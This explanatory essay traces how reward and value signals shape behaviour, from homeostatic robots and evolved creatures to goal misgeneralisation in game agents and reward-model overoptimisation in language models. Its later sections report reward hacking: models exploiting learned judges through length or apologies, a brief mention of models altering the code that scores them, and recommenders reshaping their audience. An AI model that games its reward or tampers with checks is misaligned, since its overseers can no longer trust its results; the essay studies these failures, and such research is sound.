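Hunger differs from curiosity because an animal can have enough food. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built this into a reward function in 2014. Their agent has internal quantities, such as its levels of food and water, and each quantity has a set point, or ideal level. Reward is the reduction in the agent's distance from its set points. In a simple version with food F, water W and set points F* and W*, the distance is

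D = √[(F* − F)² + (W* − W)²]

and the reward for an action is D before the action minus D after it.

Suppose both set points are 10, and the agent has 7 units of food and 6 of water. Its distance from the set points is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Eating a unit of food reduces the distance to √(2² + 4²) = 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. The table shows what happens as the agent keeps eating without drinking, and the reward a unit of water would bring at each stage.

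| Food before | Distance before | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.00 | +0.53 | +0.76 |
| 8 | 4.47 | +0.35 | +0.87 |
| 9 | 4.12 | +0.12 | +0.96 |
| 10 | 4.00 | −0.12 | +1.00 |
| 11 | 4.12 | −0.35 | +0.96 |

Each unit of food earns the agent less reward than the one before, and food eaten beyond the set point earns negative reward. As the agent eats, water becomes more attractive even though the agent is no thirstier, because thirst makes up more of the remaining distance to the set point. An agent that received +1 for every unit of food would have no reason to stop eating or to drink.

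The agent also can't increase its total reward by starving itself and then eating. With water at 6, it loses 1.00 in reward when food falls from 10 to 7, and gains exactly 1.00 back by eating three units. If later rewards count for less, the cycle is a net loss.

This signal is specific about the agent's internal state but general about how to reach it, so the agent can eat any food and find it in any way. The designer must still choose the set points and decide how to weigh a unit of food against a unit of water. Set points can also change. Chiba and Krichmar (2020), in *Neurobiologically Inspired Self-Monitoring Systems*, give the example of people under stress, whose bodies may produce less thyroid hormone. This lowers their energy needs and helps them function in poor conditions, but somewhat impairs short-term memory. A machine that could adjust its own set points would be more adaptable,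 but a set point that can rise without limit no longer prevents excess.

### Pleasure in a robot with two needs

In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) gave needs of this kind to Nao, a small humanoid robot. It had to "eat" from red balls and "drink" from green ones. Its energy and hydration each had a set point of 100 and fell steadily, and it "died" if either reached 0. If both started at 80, it had 3 minutes and 20 seconds to find both resources.

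The robot did not learn. It compared its motivation for food with its motivation for drink, each of which was

motivation = deficit + (deficit × α × cue)

The deficit was the distance below the set point, and the cue was the apparent size of the largest matching ball in view. α represented pleasure, and in some runs it rose when the robot consumed something it needed, then quickly faded. Pleasure thus made a visible resource more attractive, but it was not a reward to maximise.

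For example, suppose the robot has a food deficit of 30 and a drink deficit of 40, and sees only food, with a cue of 1. If α is 0.1, its motivation for food is 33, and it leaves to look for drink. If α is 0.6, its motivation for food is 48, and it keeps eating.

When both resources were plentiful and easy to see, the robot survived all 40 runs, and the highest fixed α kept it closest to its set points. When food and drink were on opposite sides of a box, it died in nine of ten runs with α at 0.1, two at 0.35, four at 0.6 and five when α changed with consumption. With little pleasure (low α), the robot left each resource too early, but with a lot it could go on satisfying one need while the other became dangerous. Ten runs per setting are too few to say whether 0.35 was safer than 0.6, but very low pleasure was clearly bad.

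In a third experiment, drink was scarce and the robot received an extra burst of pleasure whenever it ate or drank, regardless of need. The table gives the results for ten runs of each kind. Discomfort measures the robot's deficits on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is death.

| Extra pleasure | Deaths | Mean discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 57.6 |
| From drinking, the scarce resource | 1 | 50.1 |
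| From eating, the plentiful resource | 3 | 52.2 |

Lewis and Cañamero expected extra pleasure from the scarce drink to help. Unexpectedly, extra pleasure from the plentiful food reduced the robot's discomfort, though it left the robot's two needs less evenly satisfied. A signal unrelated to need was therefore useful in this robot, probably because it made the robot stay and consume more before moving on.

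Extra pleasure from food did not lead to endless eating, because the formula multiplies pleasure by the deficit. A robot with no food deficit has no motivation to eat, however large α is. But having a set point for each need did not guarantee a good balance between eating and drinking, and some robots with the extra pleasure still died of thirst. The experiment also couldn't test whether a robot would avoid excess, because the set point was the highest level possible.

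### A forager that became addicted

*Simple Aesthetic Sense and Addiction Emerge in Neural Relations of Cost-Benefit Decision* (Gribkova, Catanho and Gillette, 2020) describes a simulation in which set points failed to prevent runaway pursuit. The simulated forager, based on a predatory sea slug, could eat harmless prey, unpleasant prey or a "drug" that gave a very large reward but no nutrition. Each had its own smell, and the forager learned to associate smells with rewards.

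The forager had two safeguards. Eating prey made it full, which reduced its appetite. A "homeostatic reward circuit" also responded less and less to repeated reward. The researchers ran the simulation ten times in a changing environment:

1. At first there was only prey, and the forager learned the two smells.
2. When the drug appeared, the forager usually first ate it by accident while hunting nearby prey. Consumption then rose quickly, and its response to the drug weakened. Whenever it failed to find more in time, it went into a brief withdrawal.
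3. When the researchers removed the drug, withdrawal made the forager less selective, and it ate more of both prey.
4. The drug then returned with the same smell but no reward. The forager immediately began eating it again, and stopped only gradually as the association faded.

An addicted forager approached the drug across most levels of fullness and often neglected food. It avoided the drug only when it was very full or had just had a very large reward.

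The drug did not make the forager full, so fullness did little to limit how much it consumed. The reward circuit had a kind of set point that looked like a safeguard, but it regulated the response to reward, not the amount consumed. A strong response normally suppressed appetite, so as the response weakened, appetite was suppressed less. Gribkova and colleagues suggest that this would help a wild animal keep eating while food is plentiful, but with the drug it made overconsumption worse.

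The forager also combined its signals differently from the Nao robot. Its appetite added the learned attraction of a smell to the effect of hunger, so a strong enough attraction could outweigh fullness. In the robot, pleasure could only multiply an existing need. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, a drug that changed neither food nor water would earn no reward.

Set points can therefore prevent runaway pursuit if all the reward depends on the regulated quantity and the agent measures that quantity correctly. The forager's drug broke the first condition. A drug that made a starving animal feel full would break the second, and the animal would stop eating while it still needed food. Sporns and Alexander's robot, which gathered its rewards into clusters, had no such limit on its reward. It would also have slowed down if each red object had satisfied a need.

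### Language models with targets

In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models long series of decisions, described in text, in which the aim was to keep one or more quantities near a target or to balance several objectives. The models often began well but later started to maximise a quantity they were supposed to keep within bounds, or concentrated on one objective and neglected the others. Once this happened, they usually did not recover. In some runs, the models succeeded to the end.

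The early success suggests that the models understood the task, so a short test might have missed the later failure. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The result also doesn't show that homeostatic rewards fail in training, because the researchers described the targets to models that were already trained. In Lewis and Cañamero's robot, by contrast, the set point was part of the equation that chose every action, so the robot could not drift away from it however long it ran.

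## Can evolution find a better value signal than a designer?

Lewis and Cañamero chose their robot's set points by hand, as Edelman's group chose what tasted good to Darwin VII. In Edelman's theory, natural selection sets an animal's values, but his group did not evolve the values in its robots. Other researchers have used simulated evolution or an automatic search to find a value signal. In these researchers' own tests, the signals they found often beat the obvious hand-written ones, in one case by a factor of more than 300. Much less evidence exists about how such signals work in conditions the search never sampled.

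### Creatures that inherited their goals

David Ackley and Michael Littman built an influential early example in 1991. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls and carnivores. Each creature had two neural networks, as Mitchell and Forrest (1993) explain in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. An evaluation network scored how good the creature's situation was, based on what it sensed, and an action network controlled its movement. A creature inherited the starting connections of both networks, but only the action network could change during its life.

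At each step, the creature compared its latest evaluation with the one before. If the evaluation had risen, say from 0.4 to 0.6, learning made the last move more likely in that situation, and if it had fallen, less likely. The evaluation network therefore served as the creature's value system. Creatures that ate enough could reproduce, with mutations, and those that starved or met a carnivore died, so selection did not depend on scores from an experimenter.

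Ackley and Littman compared populations that both evolved and learned with populations that did only one of these. They also tested creatures with fixed random networks and creatures that moved at random. Populations that did both took longest to die out, those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out far sooner.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the original study for omitting measures of variation, statistical tests, and some of the settings needed to repeat it exactly. They rebuilt its simulated world and ran each condition 4,000 times, stopping every run at 2,000 steps.

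| Condition | Mean survival of the population | Runs still going at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 steps | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 steps | 9% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 steps | 3% |
| Random movement | 864 steps | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 steps | 2% |

The first, second and last rows are in the same order as in the original. But evolution added only about 60 steps, or 6%, to what learning achieved alone. Creatures in the learning-only condition inherited nothing, so their evaluators were presumably random, yet their populations outlasted those with fixed networks by 109 steps. Some of the benefit may have come from just being able to change. A creature with a fixed network that walks into a wall will keep walking into it, while a learner may eventually do something else.

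The rebuild also gave evolution little time, since a run lasted only 2,000 steps. Kevin Kelly reports in *Out of Control* that successful creatures in the original world lived for 25,000 steps each, so the rebuild is a weak test of selection over many generations. The form of the creature's brain mattered more than evolution did. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, mean survival with evolution and learning rose to 1,277 steps.

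Ackley and Littman also made evolution's task much easier by their choice of inputs. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that the evaluation network received the creature's health and energy, which determined which creatures died and which reproduced. Evolution only had to produce a network that rated more of each as better. Darwin VII's designers did something similar when they connected its value system to a sense of taste.

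### When good habits hid bad values

Ackley and Littman examined the genes that affected how creatures responded to food. In early generations, the genes that made the evaluator rate nearness to food as good varied little across the population, while those for the creatures' initial actions varied more. Later the pattern reversed. Creatures now approached food from birth instead of having to learn to, so mutations in the evaluator did less harm. They interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that animals once had to learn gradually becomes innate.

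Similarly, the creatures' evaluators were a poor guide for learning to evade carnivores, but this did not matter because the creatures had an inborn skill at evading them. Ackley and Littman write that a good action network had apparently "shielded the maladapted learning network from the fitness function" (quoted by Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues in *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*).

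Suppose a mutation makes the evaluator give a high score for being near a carnivore. A creature that flees from birth still survives and passes on both the good habit and the bad evaluator. Natural selection can remove the evaluator only if it leads to bad behaviour. But each escape would lower the creature's evaluation, so learning would weaken the habit a little each time. The fault would stay hidden only if the habit was strong enough, or learning slow enough, for the creature to keep fleeing all its life.

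This creature's value signal did not mark carnivores as bad, but a researcher who watched it run from them would reasonably conclude that the signal did. To check, the researcher would have to read the evaluator directly or let a creature with no inherited habits learn from it. This kind of error was less likely with the Darwin robots because their designers wrote the innate signals themselves.

Damoulas and colleagues argued that genes should specify values and leave actions to learning. Their simulated agents had to raise one or two internal "drives", such as energy, to a target level. In some populations, agents inherited a reward function and learned which actions worked. In others, they inherited preferences for particular actions and learned nothing. When the researchers reversed the effect of every action each generation, the populations with inherited rewards adapted, while those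 with inherited action preferences performed poorly and erratically. Even a reversal every 600 generations caused a sudden drop in fitness in the populations with inherited action preferences.

The learners practiced for at least 10,000 cycles before scoring began, so the comparison leaves out the mistakes they made while learning. It also varied only the effects of actions. A full drive was always good, so an inherited reward for filling it stayed correct. If the target level had changed instead, the inherited reward would have been wrong, and the agents would have learned to pursue the old target.

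### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the search for a good signal into a precise problem. They separated two things that reinforcement learning usually combines: the reward an agent learns from, and the measure by which someone judges its whole life. They called the second one fitness. The best reward function is the one whose learner achieves the highest average fitness:

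r* = argmax over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

R is the set of candidate reward functions, and P is the distribution from which the researcher draws each environment E. Agent A learns in E with reward function r, which produces a life history h with fitness F(h). A researcher can approximate the solution by training agents with each candidate in many sampled environments and keeping the candidate with the highest average fitness.

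Fitness, written as a reward, is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward does at least as well as fitness on average across the environments that P covers. Whether it does better depends on the learner.

In one example, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry, and each meal satisfied it for one step. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step. Singh and his co-authors tried 3,240 reward functions. The best was:

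| Agent's state | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | +1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | +0.5 |

This function penalised thirst by 0.04 while the agent was hungry. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward had a penalty of this kind, which probably helped because it made drinking worthwhile before the agent had learned that water led to food. When the penalty was too large, however, the agent kept its thirst down but ate too rarely. A designer could easily have guessed that thirst should be penalised, but would have had trouble guessing by how much.

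Designers sometimes miss the right kind of reward as well. In Griffioen, Smit and Eiben's *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (2008), simulated agents chose when to reproduce and learned from a hand-written reward based on energy. Learning made them less likely to mate. The researchers fixed this by adding a reward for mating, so a designer can also repair a signal by hand once its fault shows up.

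### Why eating was a poor reward for an eater

A second experiment shows why a reward can differ so much from the measure of success. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird-like agent on a 3 × 3 grid. Walls divided the grid into three corridors, and a worm lay at the far end of one. Whenever the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only from the worm's own square. Its fitness was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

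The agent learned a model of the world by counting what had followed each action, then planned its moves with that model. But it took what it could sense at the moment to be the whole state of the world, and did not remember which corridors it had just checked. With a reward of 1 for eating and 0 for everything else, it ate an average of 1.09 worms in its entire life. The design suggests how this happened:

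1. At first no action had ever led to reward, so the agent wandered at random until it found a worm and ate it.
2. Its model now predicted that entering the end of that corridor might reveal a worm. The next worm was somewhere else.
3. The agent went back and found nothing, which lowered the estimate. After one success and nine failures, for example, the model would put the chance of a worm at one in ten.
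4. The estimate kept falling but never reached zero, and the model contained no evidence of food anywhere else. The agent therefore kept returning to the same place. No worm could appear there until it had eaten one in another corridor.

An agent that moved completely at random ate 60.5 worms. The best reward that the researchers found raised the total to 408.7, or about one worm every 24 steps. It was

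reward = 0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action from two steps ago earned 0.49, and repeating one from 50 steps ago earned 0.97. Eating added only 0.15. The reward therefore sent the agent round the corridors again and again, and it ate the worms it came across.

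The reward for novelty partly made up for the agent's missing memory. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked would need about nine steps per worm, judging from the layout, and could eat more than 1,100 worms. The plain reward for eating would work well for that agent, and a strong reward for novelty could distract it. A reward that suits a weak learner may therefore work poorly for a better one. More generally, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can compensate for an agent's limitations.

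Batali and Grundy had already evolved agents that judged the consequences of their actions without direct readings of health or energy. The evolved judgments were fairly accurate but contained systematic distortions, which often made the agents behave better. One of their simulated worlds had 16 states, each described by four binary digits, and every action flipped one digit. States with two 1s were good for fitness, states with three or four were bad, and the rest were neutral. Rating a state with a single 1 above a state with none would be inaccurate, because both are neutral. But it would help an agent that looked only one step ahead, because the state with a single 1 is one action from a good state and the other is two actions away.

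Economists have a similar explanation for why people care about food instead of caring only about how many children they have. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) argue that natural selection can establish over a long history that food is worth having, but only the individual knows where the food is today.

### The Cyber Rodents

The agents described so far were simulated. Kenji Doya's group in Japan put evolved rewards into a physical robot, the Cyber Rodent, which was small and two-wheeled, with a camera and infrared sensors. It recharged by capturing battery packs from the floor. Two robots could also "mate" by exchanging program parameters through infrared ports.

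In 2008 work by Eiji Uchibe and Doya, the Cyber Rodents had three "extrinsic" rewards, which concerned avoiding collisions, recharging and mating. Evolution then searched for additional "intrinsic" rewards. In the hardware experiments, it produced rewards for seeing battery packs and other robots, which encouraged the robots to approach both. Evolution thus gave the Cyber Rodents a response to the sight of objects comparable to the one Darwin V had to learn.

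A robot rewarded for seeing batteries could just park in front of one and keep collecting the reward. Uchibe and Doya's learning method guarded against such problems by having the robot maximise intrinsic rewards while treating extrinsic rewards as constraints. Singh and colleagues describe the method as meant to guarantee that the robot's eventual behaviour matched what the extrinsic rewards implied. The designers therefore still chose what counted as success, and evolution found ways to help the robots learn it.

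Stefan Elfwing, working with Uchibe and Doya, evolved "shaping rewards" together with settings such as the learning rate. A shaping reward depends on the change in a score assigned to the agent's situation. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, if the score is 0.2 far from a battery and 0.8 beside it, approaching adds 0.6 to the reward and retreating subtracts 0.6, so driving back and forth gains nothing overall. Elfwing's group evolved the rewards in simulation, then tested them on a real robot doing the same task, foraging for batteries.

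Adding a shaping reward does not change which behaviour is optimal, and its influence fades as the agent learns. This makes it safe to search for, because a bad shaping reward can slow learning but cannot give the agent a permanent new goal. Singh and colleagues object that it is also too weak for agents with lasting limitations. Their worm-eating agent needed a permanent reason to explore, which a shaping reward could not have supplied.

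### Success in the worlds that were sampled

The optimal reward is defined for P, a distribution of environments, and is optimal only for that distribution. Suppose one reward scores 10 in ordinary environments and 0 in rare ones, while another scores 9 in both. If 5% of the sampled environments are rare, the first reward averages 9.5 and the search selects it. If the rare kind later makes up half of the environments the agent encounters, the first reward averages 5 and the second still averages 9.

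The worm-eater's reward could fail badly after a small change. If a new worm always appeared immediately in the same place as the last, an agent that stayed there and ate at every step would earn 0.147 per step, because repeating an action straight away earns nothing for novelty. A ten-step walk to the end of the next corridor and back would earn about 0.89 per step, so the agent would leave the food and walk, eating perhaps once per circuit. The plain reward for eating, which did so badly in the original world, would work better here because an agent with that reward would stay and eat almost continuously. Singh and colleagues did not run this version, but the result follows from their formula.

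A search can also leave oddities in a reward if they don't affect the score. In the world with food and water, the best reward gave 1.0 to an agent that was full and thirsty, but only 0.5 to one that was full and not thirsty. This hardly mattered in the sampled environments, where an agent was rarely full. But if a meal lasted 50 steps, the agent would get twice as much reward for putting off its next drink. A designer reading the table would probably notice the oddity, but it would be much harder to spot in an evolved neural network.

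Doya and Yuji Kanagawa later studied how much evolved rewards depend on the environment. In the simulations in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), too much food stopped rewards from evolving. Scarcer food that occasionally moved led to smaller rewards for movement. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food, as expected if selection has little effect on signals that rarely affect survival.

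The choice of fitness measure matters as much as the choice of environments. According to Kelly, Ackley noticed that his evolved creatures were overlooking some resources, so he edited their genes to make them use those resources. The edited creatures did better individually than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. They never died out, and Kelly gives no figures. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that a designer can do better than evolution on one measure and worse on another.

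One response is to keep adjusting the reward after the agent starts work. Sorg, Lewis and Singh's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010) presents a method that improves the reward using experience from the agent's own lifetime. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), the reward functions of a simulated population changed while its members learned. The population gave up a behaviour that its rewards had at first encouraged but that proved harmful, and it responded appropriately to new items in its surroundings. These tests went beyond the starting conditions, but the rewards were still changing, so the result is evidence that the population could correct its values after a change, not that its values were right beforehand. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's 2026 runs varied the starting layout but kept the same rules, and did not test evolved creatures in a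 different kind of world.

Language models can now write the candidate rewards. In Eureka, a system from 2023, GPT-4 read the code of a simulated environment and wrote reward functions as short programs. The system trained agents with these rewards, scored the agents on a separate measure of task performance, and returned the results to GPT-4, which wrote an improved batch. This is the optimal reward problem with a language model in place of random mutation. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, but this comparison used the same tasks as the search.

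A successor from 2024, DrEureka, transferred policies trained with its rewards from the simulator to real robots, including a four-legged one that walked on top of a yoga ball. The language model also chose how widely to vary physical properties such as friction during training. Because the robot's success depended on this variation as well as on the reward, it does not show that the reward alone would have worked outside the simulator.

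## Do today's trained agents fail in the same ways?

Modern agents make errors similar to the robots', and researchers have measured the modern errors much more thoroughly. The causes match most closely when two cues always coincide during training, or when a learned evaluator is accurate only for familiar behaviour. The resemblance is weaker when a large language model cheats on a test, because the model can read and alter the code that scores it, whereas Darwin VII could not inspect or alter its sense of taste.

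### Cues that coincide in training

Darwin VII's designers never separated the patterns on its blocks from the tones that came with them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested agents that played simple video games by separating features that had appeared together in training. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall.

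The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, so this was goal misgeneralisation.

Counting coins alone would have partly hidden the failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50% just by running into it.

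Langosco and colleagues also investigated what their agent had learned instead. Its "critic" estimated future reward, and its "actor" chose the moves. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. Apparently, the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall. Inferring the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have given the wrong answer, much as the evaluators of Ackley and Littman's evolved creatures were a poor guide to how the creatures behaved around carnivores.

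Two features predicted reward equally well in training, so the reward could not determine which one the agent would learn. Darwin VII's design allowed the same ambiguity, but nobody tested for it.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later find them anywhere. But varied training helped more gradually in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top right corner at first, and when Langosco and colleagues widened the area where it could appear, the agent kept relying on the location until the area was quite large.

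In another of their games, the agent's learning resembles the way Darwin V acquired values. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had never earned any reward itself but had come before it, as the sight of blobs came before a bad taste for Darwin V.

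These agents behave as if they have goals, but their behavior alone doesn't show whether they represent those goals. Langosco and colleagues' formal test compares how likely a path is for an agent seeking some reward with how likely it is for a policy with no aim. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old position scored a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and one that got stuck scored 7%. Darwin X's search for its missing platform would probably pass this test too, even if the robot was acting from habit.

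### What agents keep from earlier training

Today's language models go through several stages of training, and a value learned in one stage may survive the next. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with 108 small agents in mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most then had a second stage of training with another object. Brown and Young tested every agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and counted which object it reached first. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that had not appeared in training.

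The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. If each object received a single score for how attractive it was to an agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs left out of the calculation. Brown and Young found three main patterns:

- Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.
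- Agents went on valuing features of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal did not have them.
- A feature that both goals shared gained extra value, and it reduced what the agent learned about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross would value crosses less than one whose first goal had been a black diamond.

Psychologists use the term "blocking" for a similar effect in animals, which learn little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the reward. Darwin X's learning rule had the same property, since the robot learned less from an expected platform than from a surprising one. A 1972 theory of animal conditioning partly inspired Brown and Young's simple model, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. So the similarity is partly in how the robot and the agents learn, although Brown and Young's mazes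 are much simpler than anything a commercial model learns from.

The evidence from language models is weaker. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an early example involving DeepMind's Gopher, which had to evaluate arithmetic expressions and ask for the value of any unknown variable. When an expression had no unknown variables, Gopher still asked a question. It had apparently learned to always ask something. The outcome is the same as in CoinRun, but a redundant question is weak evidence that the model has a goal.

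### Judges that learn from human preferences

Rohde and Di Paolo's simulated agent stopped seeking light once evolution selected it by its own estimate of success. Developers of language models run a similar risk when they train a model against a learned judge, called a reward model. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person chooses the better one.
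3. Developers train a second network to give the chosen answer a higher score. This network is often a language model too, altered to produce a single number.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher.

The third step usually assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

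P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is chosen over B is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

People compared answers written before the fourth step. As the language model changes, it writes answers unlike the ones they judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives length as an example. If people tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and the language model can then get high scores with long answers that are less useful.

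Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how fast this happens. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models to score well on the smaller models. The scores the smaller models gave kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell.

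One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They described the gold score with

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original's. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

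| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further selection makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a slightly different curve, R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did hardly better than chance.

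This mechanism closely matches the Sussex experiment. In both, a fixed judge is reliable only for a limited range of behaviour, and optimisation pushes behaviour outside it. But the Sussex agent had little left to learn, whereas a language model usually has room to improve, so a flawed judge can help it for a while.

### Recent measurements of learned judges

More data delays the decline, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a model of 70 billion parameters as the gold judge. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

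√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Taken at face value, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would increase the best improvement by only about 40%. Ten times as many would raise the safe limit on K by about 2.3. The formula fitted almost as well when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's actual preference. But the gold judge was again a model, and Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences to future work.

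Some recent failures are much cruder than a gradual decline. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a language model for legal reasoning with a proxy reward. The proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The answers grew by 87 words on average, until many hit the length limit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, so the language model kept apologising and training collapsed.

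*HARVE* (2026) tested eight publicly available reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the reward model. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, against 50% for random guessing. One model did so in only 21% of the pairs that tested one trick, removing cautious wording. Even the models with the best averages make many errors that optimisation could exploit.

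Robots have this problem too. Engineers now train some robots with vision models that score the robot's progress from recordings. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that researchers have documented one such model, RoboReward, giving credit when the robot carried out the task on the wrong object. Darwin VII's taste sensor measured only conductivity, so it could not have confused two objects in this way, but it was also useless for scoring any other task.

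Developers can collect new human judgments and retrain the reward model as behaviour changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that this slows the decline but helps less each time. It also notes that a judge that reasons before scoring can do better on a fixed set of test answers, but lose this advantage or do worse when a language model optimises against it.

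### Agents that change their own data

Sporns and Alexander's robot gradually pushed red objects into clusters, which changed how often it met a reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the same general problem in simulation. Its main example is a news recommender that developers score on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict.

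They first isolated the effect in a small game. On each turn, an agent either cooperated or defected, and its reward also depended on what it had done the turn before:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next turn's reward by 1. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent counted only its immediate reward. They wanted it to defect, because an agent that ignores the future has no reason to change its later situations for its own benefit.

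Agents with a simple learning rule defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations often cooperated, even though the rewards and the discount factor had not changed. Copying favoured agents that had cooperated on the previous turn and were now benefiting from it. Agents using a different learning rule, Q-learning, kept cooperating in three out of five runs without any copying.

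The researchers next simulated a news service. They assumed that seeing an article increases a reader's interest in similar ones, and that readers who dislike what they see visit less often. These assumptions built in some change in the audience. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

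Sporns and Alexander's robot most resembles the recommender trained without population-based training. Both changed their surroundings as a by-product of ordinary behaviour, without being selected for it. Population-based training leads to the same outcome but adds another cause, because it preferentially copies learners that benefit from the change.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that another learner would benefit from any change it made. This nearly eliminated the unwanted cooperation in the small game but did not work well in the news simulation. The method would probably not have stopped the robot from making clusters, because the robot was not making them for a later benefit.

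OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

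The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. During training, though, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI thinks later training strengthened the habit by reusing answers that earlier models had written. The company found many goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

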